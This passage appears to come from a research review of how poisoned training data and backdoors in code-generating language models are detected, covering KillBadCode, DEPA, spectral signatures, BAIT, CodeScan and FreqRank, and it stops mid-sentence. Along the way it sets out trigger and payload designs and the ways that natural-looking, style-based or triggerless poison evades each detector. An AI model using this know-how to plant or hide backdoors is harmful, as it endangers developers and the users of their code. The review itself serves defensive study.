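Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's. In one example, the first model used MD5, while the second used the more secure SHA-256. The two models had almost the same coding ability. The first solved 51% of the HumanEval tasks and the second 50%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their functions were also about equally similar to the human-written versions.

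Semgrep findings of all kinds fell by 69%, but these include matters such as maintainability. Security findings fell by only 45%, from about 5,000 to 2,800, based on the percentages in the paper. Some of the remaining flaws may come from the base model's original training data, which the researchers couldn't filter.

The study used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the results. A weakness that Semgrep has no rule for would have stayed in the training data and gone unnoticed in the model's output.

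Xia and Alalfi ran a similar experiment with Bandit, which flagged 6,965 of 113,811 functions, about 6%. They trained one model on the full set and another without the flagged functions, then gave both models five security tasks. The filtered model did better on one task, where it used a safer form of database query and the other model's query was open to SQL injection. Most of the code from both models didn't work, so there was little to compare, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

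Neither experiment involved deliberate poisoning. If Semgrep caught the same proportion of 160 planted files as it did in Improta's set at 5% poisoning, about 67 would remain. The experiments on sample counts suggest 67 could be enough for some attacks. An attacker who had tested the payload against Semgrep might lose no files.

Deleting flagged files would destroy evidence. An organisation can instead exclude them from training but store them with their provenance records, so that an auditor can later check whether several came from the same account.

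### Teaching a model to write safer code

Another option is to add training that favours secure code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports that models remained highly insecure after ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. An earlier method forced a choice between secure code and working code. The paper's method, SafeCoder, combines ordinary instruction tuning with training on security examples, and improved security without the same loss of function.

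*SecPI* (2026) describes a similar approach for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 examples of security reasoning made the models write secure code more often, even when the prompt didn't mention security. Their performance on unrelated programming tasks stayed fairly stable.

Asking for secure code in the prompt is much easier but seems to achieve less. *Broken by Default* (2026) compared the output of five models on 50 prompts with and without security instructions. The instructions reduced the average share of vulnerable results only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and one model did slightly worse with them. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer models may respond better.

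These three studies concern ordinary insecure code, and their results may not apply to a planted backdoor.

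## Can statistical tests separate poisoned samples from clean ones?

Statistical tests flag samples that differ from the rest of the training set, on the assumption that planted samples are unusual in some measurable way. Unlike scanners, they don't need a rule for each weakness. Some tests use only the text of the samples. Others need a model trained on the suspicious data and compare the lists of numbers that model uses to represent each sample.

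### Perplexity

Perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text, comes from the probability that the model gives each token. For a text of *t* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ) / *t*)

If each of eight tokens has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, the same as for guessing between two equally likely options each time. If someone inserts a ninth token with a probability of 1/1,024 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity doubles to 4. Deleting that token brings it back to 2. Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rises and falls with it and is often easier to work with.

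### KillBadCode: deleting one token at a time

Programmers repeat themselves a great deal, so even a simple model can predict much of what they write. A trigger tends to interrupt the familiar patterns. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, used this to build KillBadCode, which searches a dataset for tokens whose removal makes the code easier to predict. It has five steps:

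1. Train a small language model on about 2,000 pieces of code believed to be clean. The model predicts each token from the three before it.
2. Compute the model's cross-entropy on a sample from the suspicious dataset.
3. Delete one token, compute the cross-entropy again, put the token back and move on to the next. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, record the token and the size of the drop.
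4. After doing this for every sample, add up the drops for each token.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as possible triggers, and remove every sample that contains one of them.

The fourth step matters because harmless tokens can also look odd. In one file the researchers examined, deleting the ordinary token `hex` helped the model more than deleting the trigger `rb`, but deleting `rb` helped more in total across the whole dataset. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose deleting `hex` lowers the cross-entropy by 0.9 in a single file, and deleting `rb` lowers it by 0.2 in each of 200 poisoned files. The totals are then 0.9 for `hex` and 40 for `rb`.

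ONION, an earlier tool for detecting triggers in natural-language text, checks each text separately. When Sun and colleagues adapted it to code, it wrongly flagged 63% to 80% of the clean samples, depending on the task, and found only 25% to 43% of the poisoned ones.

In one test, the researchers replaced this simple prediction model with CodeLlama, a large code model, and the false positive rate rose from 3.81% to 92.87%. They explain that a large model can use the whole file to make its predictions, so one strange token has little effect. The small model uses only three tokens at a time, and the trigger never appeared in its training data. It also took 20 minutes to run, compared with more than 21 hours for CodeLlama.

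How KillBadCode splits code into tokens is just as important. With CodeLlama's tokenizer, it found all the poisoned samples in the defect-detection tests. Its average recall was only 8.37% with a coarser tokenizer from CodeBERT, an older model, probably because a trigger like `rb` was no longer a separate token.

### Results in 20 tests

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five attacks on each of four tasks, poisoning 1% of the training samples each time. Two attacks added a short token such as `rb` to a name, two inserted dead code, and one renamed variables. KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests.

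| Task | Training samples | False positive rate, lowest to highest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether C code has a defect | 21,854 | 3.0% to 23.4% | 20 minutes |
| Deciding whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing | 90,102 | 2.5% to 15.6% | 21 minutes |
| Finding Python code from a description | 251,820 | 1.1% to 20.3% | 43 minutes |
| Repairing Java code | 46,680 | 0.5% to 3.8% | 5 minutes |

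The paper's abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, but the 20 individual rates average 6.8%. At 8.30%, filtering a million clean files would discard 83,000 of them. The renamed variables caused the most false alarms in every task.

The false alarms occur partly because KillBadCode always selects ten tokens, even if the attacker used only one or nobody poisoned the dataset. If a common token is among the ten, KillBadCode removes every clean sample that contains it.

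The paper's precision figures are too high for a dataset with so little poison. It reports a precision of 96.42% for the `rb` trigger in defect detection. At a 1% poisoning rate, about 219 of the 21,854 samples are poisoned. A false positive rate of 3.81% would also flag about 824 clean samples, so only 21% of the flagged samples would be poisoned. The published figure fits a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples.

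Removing the flagged samples did little harm to the resulting models. In defect detection, accuracy averaged 61.65% after cleaning, compared with 63.50% for a model trained on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%. The clean model's rate was 30.82% because it often mistook defective code for sound code.

In code repair, an attack that used five alternative tokens still succeeded 15.18% of the time after KillBadCode cleaned the data, although it never worked on a model trained on clean data. This result is difficult to explain. If KillBadCode had removed every poisoned sample, the rate should have been close to zero.

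None of the tasks was code completion. Code repair comes closest because the model writes code, but the payload was always the same tiny program, unrelated to the code being repaired. An attacker who wants a plausible line in a Flask function needs a less conspicuous payload.

### DeTBadCode's two extra filters

*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends KillBadCode into DeTBadCode, which keeps the first four steps and adds two filters to discard fewer clean samples.

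The first filter checks whether a suspicious token is associated with a particular label. In the defect-detection attacks, every poisoned sample is labeled "not defective", so the trigger appears unusually often with that label. A token that appears about equally often with both labels is probably not a trigger, so the filter removes it from the list.

The second filter checks whether the suspicious tokens in each sample can be removed harmlessly. For example, removing `rb` from the name `get_credential_rb` doesn't change what the name means or break the program. If none of a sample's suspicious tokens can be removed this way, DeTBadCode keeps the sample.

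Yuan and colleagues tested the filters on the attacks that had caused many false alarms. In defect detection, the false positive rate for dead code that varied from sample to sample fell from 14.88% to 2.04%. For renamed variables, it fell from 23.43% to 14.41%, which is still high. Recall stayed at 100%, and the extra work took 3 to 12 minutes per dataset.

It is less clear how the first filter would work on ordinary source files, since a code-completion sample has no label. An auditor could use the presence of a suspected payload, such as the direct jinja2 call, in place of a label, but would need to know what the attacker wants the model to write.

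### When the reference code isn't clean

Both tools depend on a small collection of reference code, which must be clean. When Yuan and colleagues put the trigger into 0.5% of this code, recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. The reference code doesn't have to closely resemble the dataset under investigation. In one comparison, taking it from a different Java collection raised the false positive rate only from 2.50% to 3.81%.

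In a reference set of 2,000 snippets, 0.5% is ten snippets. The collapse makes sense because once a model has been exposed to the trigger, the trigger no longer registers as unusual. An organisation that takes its reference code from the same unvetted source as its training data could therefore get a reassuring result only because both contain the trigger.

Yuan and colleagues recommend taking the code from a well-known benchmark and checking some of it by hand. They also suggest splitting the code into several parts, training a small model on each and comparing the lists of suspicious tokens that the models produce. If one part's list is very different from the others, the auditor can leave that part out. This seems most useful when the trigger is confined to a few parts, since the lists will be similar if the trigger has spread to all of them.

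### Triggers that look natural

An attacker who knows about these tools can try to make the trigger blend in. Sun and colleagues tested two attacks that chose triggers to suit the surrounding code, and KillBadCode still found about 95% of the poisoned samples. DeTBadCode had more trouble with triggers written by a language model. On the defect detection task, it found 94.22% of the poisoned samples but wrongly flagged 23.52% of the clean ones.

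Sun and colleagues also tried the common token `get` as a trigger in code search. Inserting it made the code no harder to predict, but the attack barely worked. The token appears in 61.48% of the Python samples, in too many harmless contexts for the model to associate it with the attacker's goal. This suggests that an attacker has to choose between a trigger that works and one that looks natural.

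The ordinary import line `from flask import render_template` is a counterexample, because it worked well as a trigger in the 2024 attack study on code completion. The line is common in Flask files but rare elsewhere. Deleting part of a correct, familiar import is unlikely to make a file easier to predict. Sun and colleagues didn't test KillBadCode on such a trigger.

KillBadCode and DeTBadCode are also unsuitable for triggers in comments, so they can't be used against the simplest of the Flask attacks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack based on code style could defeat DeTBadCode too, because such an attack doesn't insert any particular token. *Poison with Style* describes an attack of this kind that uses Yapf formatting.

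### DEPA: checking code line by line

Dead code usually fills whole lines, so testing one token at a time may be the wrong approach. For example, deleting `range` from the harmless but pointless loop `for i in range(0)` leaves an even stranger line. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DEPA, a tool that deletes complete lines instead.

For each line of a program, DEPA makes a copy of the program without that line. CodeLlama then measures the perplexity of each copy together with the description of what the program should do. A line's score is the average perplexity of all the copies that contain it. DEPA flags a line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the program.

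Suppose a program has five lines and one is dead code. Removing the dead line gives a perplexity of 3, while removing any other line gives 6. The dead line's score is 6, because all four copies that contain it have that perplexity. Every other line scores (6 + 6 + 6 + 3) / 4 = 5.25. The average score is 5.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the limit is 5.85 and only the dead line exceeds it.

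Tsai and colleagues judged the tool by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DEPA and ONION both scored low when 5% of the programs were poisoned. DEPA's average F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.14 for the best version of ONION, where 1 is a perfect score. Flagging every program would score about 0.10, so some versions of ONION, at 0.09, were no better than that.

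DEPA probably scored low because it compares each line only with others in the same program. Even a clean program has some line that is harder to predict than the rest, and DEPA flags the whole program if it flags a single line. Raising the limit to 1.9 standard deviations increased the average F1 to 0.45, but the researchers found that value by trying several on the test data.

DEPA was much better at locating the dead code within a poisoned program. Its average accuracy at this was 0.85, while the best versions of ONION with two different models reached 0.41 and 0.31. The tool could therefore help a reviewer who already suspects a file find the dead code in it.

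Ordinary programming tools can't do the same job. Vulture and Pylint, which check Python programs for unused code, found none of the planted dead code. One example was a loop that runs only while a random number between 0 and 1 is greater than 68, which a person can see will never happen.

DEPA may be too slow for real source files. It processed 149 programs a minute in a collection that averaged about eight lines per program, but only 5.5 a minute in one that averaged 27. A longer program needs more copies, and each copy takes longer to process. At the slower rate, 80,000 files would take about ten days on the researchers' two graphics cards, and many files in public repositories are far longer than 27 lines.

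Tsai and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries many versions of the dead code and keeps those that DEPA is least likely to detect. DEPA's F1 score fell to 0.19. They acknowledge that DEPA also has difficulty with renamed variables, statements that run over several lines, and languages such as C++ that allow several statements on one line.

### Spectral signatures

A trained model turns each sample into a representation, often a list of several hundred numbers. If the model has learned to recognise a trigger, the samples that contain it may share a pattern in these numbers that is not visible in the text. Tran, Li and Madry proposed a test based on this idea for image classifiers in 2018, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi later adapted it to code.

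The auditor first trains a model on the suspicious data and records its representation of every sample. Subtracting the average representation from each one centres the data around zero. The centred representations become the rows of a matrix. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the direction in which the rows vary most, known as the top singular vector. With *r* for a sample's representation, *m* for the average and *v* for that direction, the sample's score is

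score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the sample's position along the direction *v*. Squaring this position gives high scores to samples far from the centre on either side. The usual rule is to remove the highest-scoring samples, up to 1.5 times the number the auditor expects to be poisoned.

Here is an example with five samples and only two numbers in each representation. Sample P is poisoned.

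| Sample | Representation | After subtracting the average (2, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| D | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| P | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

After centring, the squares add up to 20 in the first column and 4 in the second. The columns are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is (1, 0). Each score is therefore the square of the centred first number, and P stands out clearly.

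Now suppose the model represents P as (1, 3), in the middle of the other samples. The first number is the same for every sample, so only the second varies. A, B, C and D still score 1, but P scores 0. The auditor would remove every clean sample before reaching the poisoned one.

The share of poisoned samples also affects the result. If they make up a share *p* of the data and their average lies at a distance *d* from the clean average, they add *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance in that direction. In the first example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, well above the variance of 0.8 in the second number. If only 1% of a larger dataset looked like P, those samples would add about 0.25, while the harmless variation in the second number would be about 1. The top singular vector would then align with the second number, and the poisoned samples would score close to zero.

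Including more than one direction can therefore help. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi got better results on code with the top ten singular vectors than with one. In the example with 1% poison, adding the second direction would make the poisoned samples stand out again.

### Tuning the test for code

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) suspected that spectral signatures had performed badly on code because researchers kept reusing the same settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, they tried 28 combinations of settings, varying the number of singular vectors, the model that produced the representations, and the share of data to remove. They tested each combination against nine attacks, and the 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors.

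The models learned to summarise Python functions, and the backdoor made them output one fixed sentence instead. The triggers were a fixed piece of code, code generated from a grammar, or changes adapted to each file. Between 1% and 10% of the training data was poisoned. The researchers removed the suspicious samples, retrained the model, and measured how often the attack still worked.

The best settings beat the usual ones in five of the nine attacks:

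| Trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Generated from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Generated from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each file | 10% | 39% | 14% |

In the other four, both settings reduced the success rate to zero. These included all three attacks with 1% poison.

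The number of singular vectors made the biggest difference when poison was rare. When 1% of samples were poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.80% of the time on average with one to three vectors and 10.80% with ten or more. This would make sense if a few poisoned samples don't produce the largest variation. Le and colleagues also recommend fewer vectors when there is more poison, but the evidence for this is weaker because the averages at 5% and 10% differed by only a few percentage points and their margins of error overlapped.

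An auditor would have trouble choosing the best settings, because the researchers found them by training a new model for each combination and testing it with the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. The researchers also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so when 1% of it was poisoned, they discarded at least nine clean samples for every poisoned one.

The study shows that recall can be a poor measure of a defence. The correlation between recall and the reduction in attack success was only 0.31. If 10% of 100,000 samples are poisoned, a test with 90% recall leaves 1,000 poisoned samples in the dataset, far more than many attacks need. The share of remaining samples that were clean had a stronger correlation, 0.76. Researchers can use this share to compare defences, but an auditor can't calculate it without knowing which samples are poisoned.

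### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, also starts with a model trained on the suspicious data. It records the activations in the model's last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the output. Poisoned and clean samples may lead to similar outputs for different reasons, and the method assumes that this difference appears in the activations.

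The auditor compresses each sample's long list of activations into a few numbers, then divides the samples into two groups. A common way to divide them is k-means, which places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The auditor then treats the smaller group as the suspected poison.

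In the first version of the earlier example, k-means would put P in a group of its own. In the second version, it would separate the samples whose second number is 2 from those whose second number is 4, which has nothing to do with poison. The method always produces two groups, even when the data is clean. In a real code dataset, the groups might differ in program length or in the library used.

Sun and colleagues ran both methods in their 20 tests, with 1% of the data poisoned. Activation clustering found almost all the poisoned samples in two tests, but its average recall for the four tasks ranged from 17% to 55%, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter to a third of the clean samples. Spectral signatures' average recall was between 1% and 26%. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own, and Le and colleagues' results suggest that different settings could have helped.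 Still, an auditor who didn't tune these tools carefully might do equally badly.

Both methods also require training on the suspicious data first, and usually again after the samples are removed. In the code-repair tests, they took almost 25 hours, compared with 5 minutes for KillBadCode.

### CodeGarrison: learning from known attacks

*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) describes CodeGarrison, which is trained on examples of clean and poisoned code, like a spam filter, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which direction or group contains the poison. It uses representations from existing models, including CodeBERT and Code2Vec, so the auditor doesn't first have to train a model on the suspicious dataset.

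CodeGarrison classified 93.5% of samples correctly, compared with 89.3% to 91.1% for ONION, depending on the attack. Accuracy alone is not enough to estimate how many false alarms to expect in a dataset where poisoned samples are rare.

A harder test left each of four attacks out of the training data in turn, then measured how well CodeGarrison detected the missing attack. Accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 95.1% for three of the attacks, but fell from 90.3% to 60.9% for the fourth, CodeFooler. Ghannoum and Ghafari note that CodeFooler often produces long or meaningless variable names that people would find suspicious, so CodeGarrison did worst on the attack that a human reviewer might notice most easily.

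The attacks are also rather different from planting insecure code. They mostly rename variables until a model misinterprets a program that still works the same way. In one example, changing `array` to `ordered list` makes Code2Vec label a counting function as a sorting function. CodeGarrison may detect such changes well but fail to recognise a Flask page that calls jinja2 directly, where the variable names can stay the same.

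### Poison without a trigger

In her study of triggerless poisoning, Improta also tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, and both did worse than Semgrep on the same 1,200 samples. She trained three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, with 0% to 20% of the samples poisoned.

The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with CodeT5+ and 20% poison. The test flagged about 120 samples, half of them poisoned, and missed 180 of the 240 poisoned samples. At 5% poison, the F1 score was 0.19. The test found about 17 of 60 poisoned samples, while a random selection of the same size would have found about 6. Removing the flagged samples would still leave most of the poisoned ones in the data.

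CodeBERT did much worse. At 20% poison, using its representations uncovered only about 4 of the 240 poisoned samples, whereas picking 120 samples at random would have found about 24. Its representations apparently made the poisoned samples look more typical than the clean ones, as in the second version of the numerical example. Improta suspects the cause was that the model's representations were weak, since CodeBERT also wrote the worst code of the three.

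Activation clustering reached an F1 score of 0.40 with AST-T5 and 0.34 with CodeT5+, again at 20% poison. Flagging every sample at that level would score 0.33. On clean data, the method wrongly flagged 61% of the samples with one way of compressing and grouping the activations, but only 1% with another. An auditor who doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned has no obvious way to choose between the two.

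Even these scores come from unrealistically high levels of poison. Improta notes that attacks can succeed with less than 3%.

These tests did poorly mainly because they all rely on poison being statistically unusual. A trigger makes poison easier to detect because it adds the same strange feature to many samples and gives the model something new to learn. Without a trigger, an insecure sample may look just like a careless programmer's code. KillBadCode and DEPA have the same weakness in principle, since an ordinary call to an unsafe function needn't be hard to predict. Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode only on attacks with triggers, and Tsai and colleagues tested DEPA only on dead code.

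The models' design may also have made poisoned samples harder to detect in Improta's test. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder reads the description and the decoder writes the code. Improta took the representations for spectral signatures from the encoder, but the attack had changed only the code, so the test presumably had little direct information about the change.

### Newer model designs

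Improta's two stronger models had 220 million and 226 million parameters, far fewer than a modern coding assistant has. Most current code models also have only a decoder, which processes the description and the code as one sequence. Improta wrote that spectral signatures and activation clustering apply only to models with both an encoder and a decoder, but Le and colleagues tried spectral signatures on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a decoder-only model.

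With 1% poison, replacing the usual settings with ones chosen for that level cut the adapted trigger's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and the grammar-generated trigger's from 100% to 50%, but the fixed trigger's stayed at 100%. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the researchers tested very few cases. Oddly, the fixed trigger, which is the simplest, was the hardest to remove, although a repeated piece of code should leave the clearest common feature.

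A decoder-only model could in theory make triggerless poisoning easier to detect, since a representation taken at the end of a sample would reflect the insecure code as well as the description. Le and colleagues used triggers in all their attacks, so they didn't test this.

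## Can testing the trained model reveal poisoned data?

An organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model usually gets the parameters but not the training data. Other organisations have the data, but their scanners and statistical tests may have missed disguised or triggerless poison. Both can still test the model, because an attack only works if it changes what the model writes.

An auditor can test the model by having it complete unfinished Flask functions. With the right task, this could expose poisoning that works without a trigger, but it may miss a backdoor because the payload can be very rare when the trigger is absent. An auditor can't try every possible trigger, so researchers have looked for ways to draw out the payload without one.

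### BAIT: guessing how the payload begins

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from those before it, so a poisoned sample teaches it both to produce the payload after the trigger and to continue the payload once it has begun. If the auditor supplies the payload's first token, the model may complete the payload without the trigger.

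Since the auditor doesn't know that token, BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary. It adds each one to the end of 20 clean prompts and compares the continuations. Suppose the prompts ask about national parks, children's meals and the news, and BAIT adds "Click" to each. A clean model will continue differently each time, but a model poisoned to advertise a malicious link may write the same sentence after all of them.

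At each step, BAIT averages each candidate token's probability over the 20 prompts and usually picks the token with the highest average. The Q-score is the mean of the chosen tokens' averages over the whole sequence, and BAIT judges the model to be backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

An average over 20 prompts can be misleading. In one poisoned model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. When several tokens have similar averages, BAIT therefore looks one step ahead and keeps the token that makes the following token most predictable.

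Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower limit for the probability of the payload's token number *t*, given the payload tokens before it:

*εα*^(2*t*/*m*) / (*εα*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *β*^(1/*m*)) / (*V* − 1))

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, *m* is the payload's length in tokens and *V* is the vocabulary size. The average probability the model gives the full correct answer is *α* for poisoned samples and *β* for clean ones. Because *V* is large, the last term is tiny and the limit is close to *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*). With *α* = 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, the limit is 0.78 for the tenth token, even if only 1% of the data is poisoned.

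The derivation assumes that the payload never appears in clean data, so its opening tokens identify a poisoned sample almost as well as the trigger does. This assumption is more realistic for a strange slogan than for code. The unsafe Flask ending starts with `with open(`, as do many harmless pieces of Python.

In tests on 153 language models, BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Three of the models were closed models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US programme on backdoor detection. BAIT can scan a model without access to its parameters, but it needs the probabilities of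 the model's output tokens, which not every provider reveals.

A Microsoft team got weaker results when it tried BAIT on its own poisoned models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 43% to 92% for three model families. On a fourth, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

### Why code defeats BAIT

BAIT relies on a payload appearing in the same words every time, but Yan and colleagues show that payloads in code rarely do. After `with`, a poisoned model may open `index.html` in one completion and `order.html` in another, then pass either file to jinja2. The flaw is the same, but because the file names differ, BAIT may stop extending `with` after a few tokens. If it continues, the unrelated code after the payload lowers the Q-score.

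Clean code causes false positives because it is repetitive. After the token `month`, a model may write a list beginning with January, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT treats this consistency as a sign of poisoning.

To measure the first problem separately, Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the payload's true first token. It still recovered the payload from only 36 of 84 poisoned models, or 42.9%. In a full scan, BAIT also wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

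### How CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to compare the structure of the code instead of its exact words. Their paper is due to appear at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. The scan has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and collects clean prompts for a task where it could occur. The researchers used 20 prompts per weakness.
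2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of every prompt, and the model writes up to 60 tokens.
3. CodeScan removes comments and blank lines, turns each remaining line into a syntax tree, and replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that open different files now look the same.
4. Working line by line, it groups completions with matching trees and follows any group that clearly outnumbers the others.
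5. It restores the details by choosing the most common version of each argument within the group.
6. A language model judges whether the resulting code contains the chosen weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the code. If not, CodeScan tries the next token.

In the fourth step, CodeScan follows the largest group if it has more than five completions and is at least twice the size of the next one. Otherwise, it calculates how evenly the completions are spread over the groups, using entropy:

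*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ)

Each *p* is one group's share of the completions. For *k* groups, *H* has a maximum of log₂ *k*, which it reaches when all the groups are the same size. If *H* is more than 85% of this maximum, CodeScan stops following the code at that line. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

In an example with invented numbers, 16 of the 20 completions after `with` open a template file on the first line, and the next largest group has two. CodeScan follows the 16. On the second line, 14 of those 16 call jinja2 directly, so CodeScan follows them. On the third line, the 14 completions split into ten groups, one with three completions, two with two and seven with one. The entropy is 3.18, close to the maximum of 3.32, so CodeScan stops and sends the first two lines to the language model.

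The fifth step is necessary because a single argument can make code unsafe. For instance, a program that downloads a web page may pass an argument that turns off the check of the site's security certificate. Without the fifth step, the placeholders would hide that argument.

The sixth step filters out harmless repetition such as the list of months. It also has to recognise disguised payloads, so Yan and colleagues tested newer reviewers on 300 samples rewritten in the manner of CodeBreaker. On the half meant to get past GPT-4, GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws without a hint and 23% when told which weakness to look for. GPT-5 mini, the reviewer in CodeScan's main tests, found 95% without the hint and 98% with it. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure either model's false-alarm rate.

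### CodeScan's results on 117 models

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, most with about 7 billion parameters. They used four kinds of attack (an openly insecure payload, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker), with and without triggers. Each payload introduced one of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, or a server that accepts connections on every network interface.

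CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models, and the published precision figures imply that it recovered the right payload from 81 of them. Its average F1 score was about 0.98, but this counts only poisoned models, and a "false positive" here means a poisoned model flagged for the wrong code. CodeScan also wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%).

CodeScan checked each clean model for one weakness, so an auditor who checks for several should expect more false alarms. If each scan had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, ten scans would wrongly flag a clean model more than half the time. The 7.4% rate is based on two errors, which are too few for a reliable estimate. An auditor can dismiss some false alarms by reading the code that CodeScan displays.

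The language model seems to do much of the detecting. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and had the language model review all the completions, it still flagged every poisoned model, with 3 false alarms instead of 2. However, that version sometimes had an advantage, because it could use the payload's true first token if time ran out. The structural comparison mainly saves time and money, cutting the average scan from almost three hours to 58 minutes.

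In the main tests, the researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data, far more than many attacks need. They also tried smaller amounts on one model with an openly insecure Flask payload, starting at about 0.2%, or 160 of 80,000 samples. CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack had a low success rate. This suggests an attacker can't easily avoid detection by planting fewer samples. But the researchers supplied the first token in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a full search would have found the payload.

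### The auditor has to name the weakness

CodeScan can find only weaknesses that the auditor has listed in advance, because both the prompts and the reviewer's question depend on them. A scan for cross-site scripting uses unfinished web pages, which don't call for a database query. A scan for common coding flaws would probably miss the false package name "bs5" from the *Thought-Transfer* experiment, since the line's only flaw is the package it imports.

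Yan and colleagues argue that this matches normal security work, where teams concentrate on a few serious and well-known weaknesses. They also successfully tested two more. But at 58 minutes each, scans for 15 weaknesses would take about 14 hours per model, and somebody would have to collect suitable prompts for each weakness.

A scan can find some of a model's payloads and miss others. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to produce three versions of the unsafe Flask code in response to the same trigger. CodeScan found two of them. The third rarely appeared even when the trigger was present, so the attacker would have gained little from it, but removing only the payloads CodeScan had found would have left it in the model.

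### FreqRank: starting from a suspicious prompt

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes FreqRank, a tool for developers who have noticed a strange suggestion from an assistant and kept the prompt that led to it. The tool inserts ten unrelated snippets into the prompt, one at a time, and collects the model's response to each version. Most of the output changes with the prompt, but a payload tends to stay the same as long as the trigger is there.

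FreqRank finds strings that the model's responses share, keeps the ten longest and ranks them by how often they occur. A person then decides whether any of them is malicious. To find the trigger, FreqRank collects the prompts that produced the malicious string and ranks the text they share in the same way. The auditor can check the result by adding the suspected trigger to new prompts.

Borana and colleagues tested FreqRank on nine malicious models that completed, generated or summarised code. They made six by fine-tuning, with 5,400 poisoned samples among 90,000, and the other three by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash hidden instructions. The malicious string was among FreqRank's top five suggestions in 98% of cases, or 81% with three altered prompts instead of ten. FreqRank could identify the trigger from as few as four prompts, even when half of them didn't contain it.

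Every prompt in the main detection test contained the trigger. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor at work won't have such prompts, so FreqRank is more useful for investigating an incident than for approving a new model. Each task also used one fixed string as its payload, such as a division by zero for code completion. If a payload's variable and file names changed with the prompt, as in the Flask example, the responses would share only shorter pieces of it.

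*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes another check, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which runs while people are using the model. It treats a conflict between the model's reasoning and its answer as a sign of a backdoor. The check needs no access to the parameters or training data, but it can't check an assistant that completes code without giving any reasoning.

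### Recovering poisoned samples from the model's files

Microsoft's scanner can recover parts of the poisoned data from the model. Language models memorise some of their training samples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned samples more often and more accurately than clean samples. The scanner needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or payload.

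The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. The model then generates a conversation, often repeating one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and looks for strings that recur, since every poisoned sample contains the trigger.

The scanner then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

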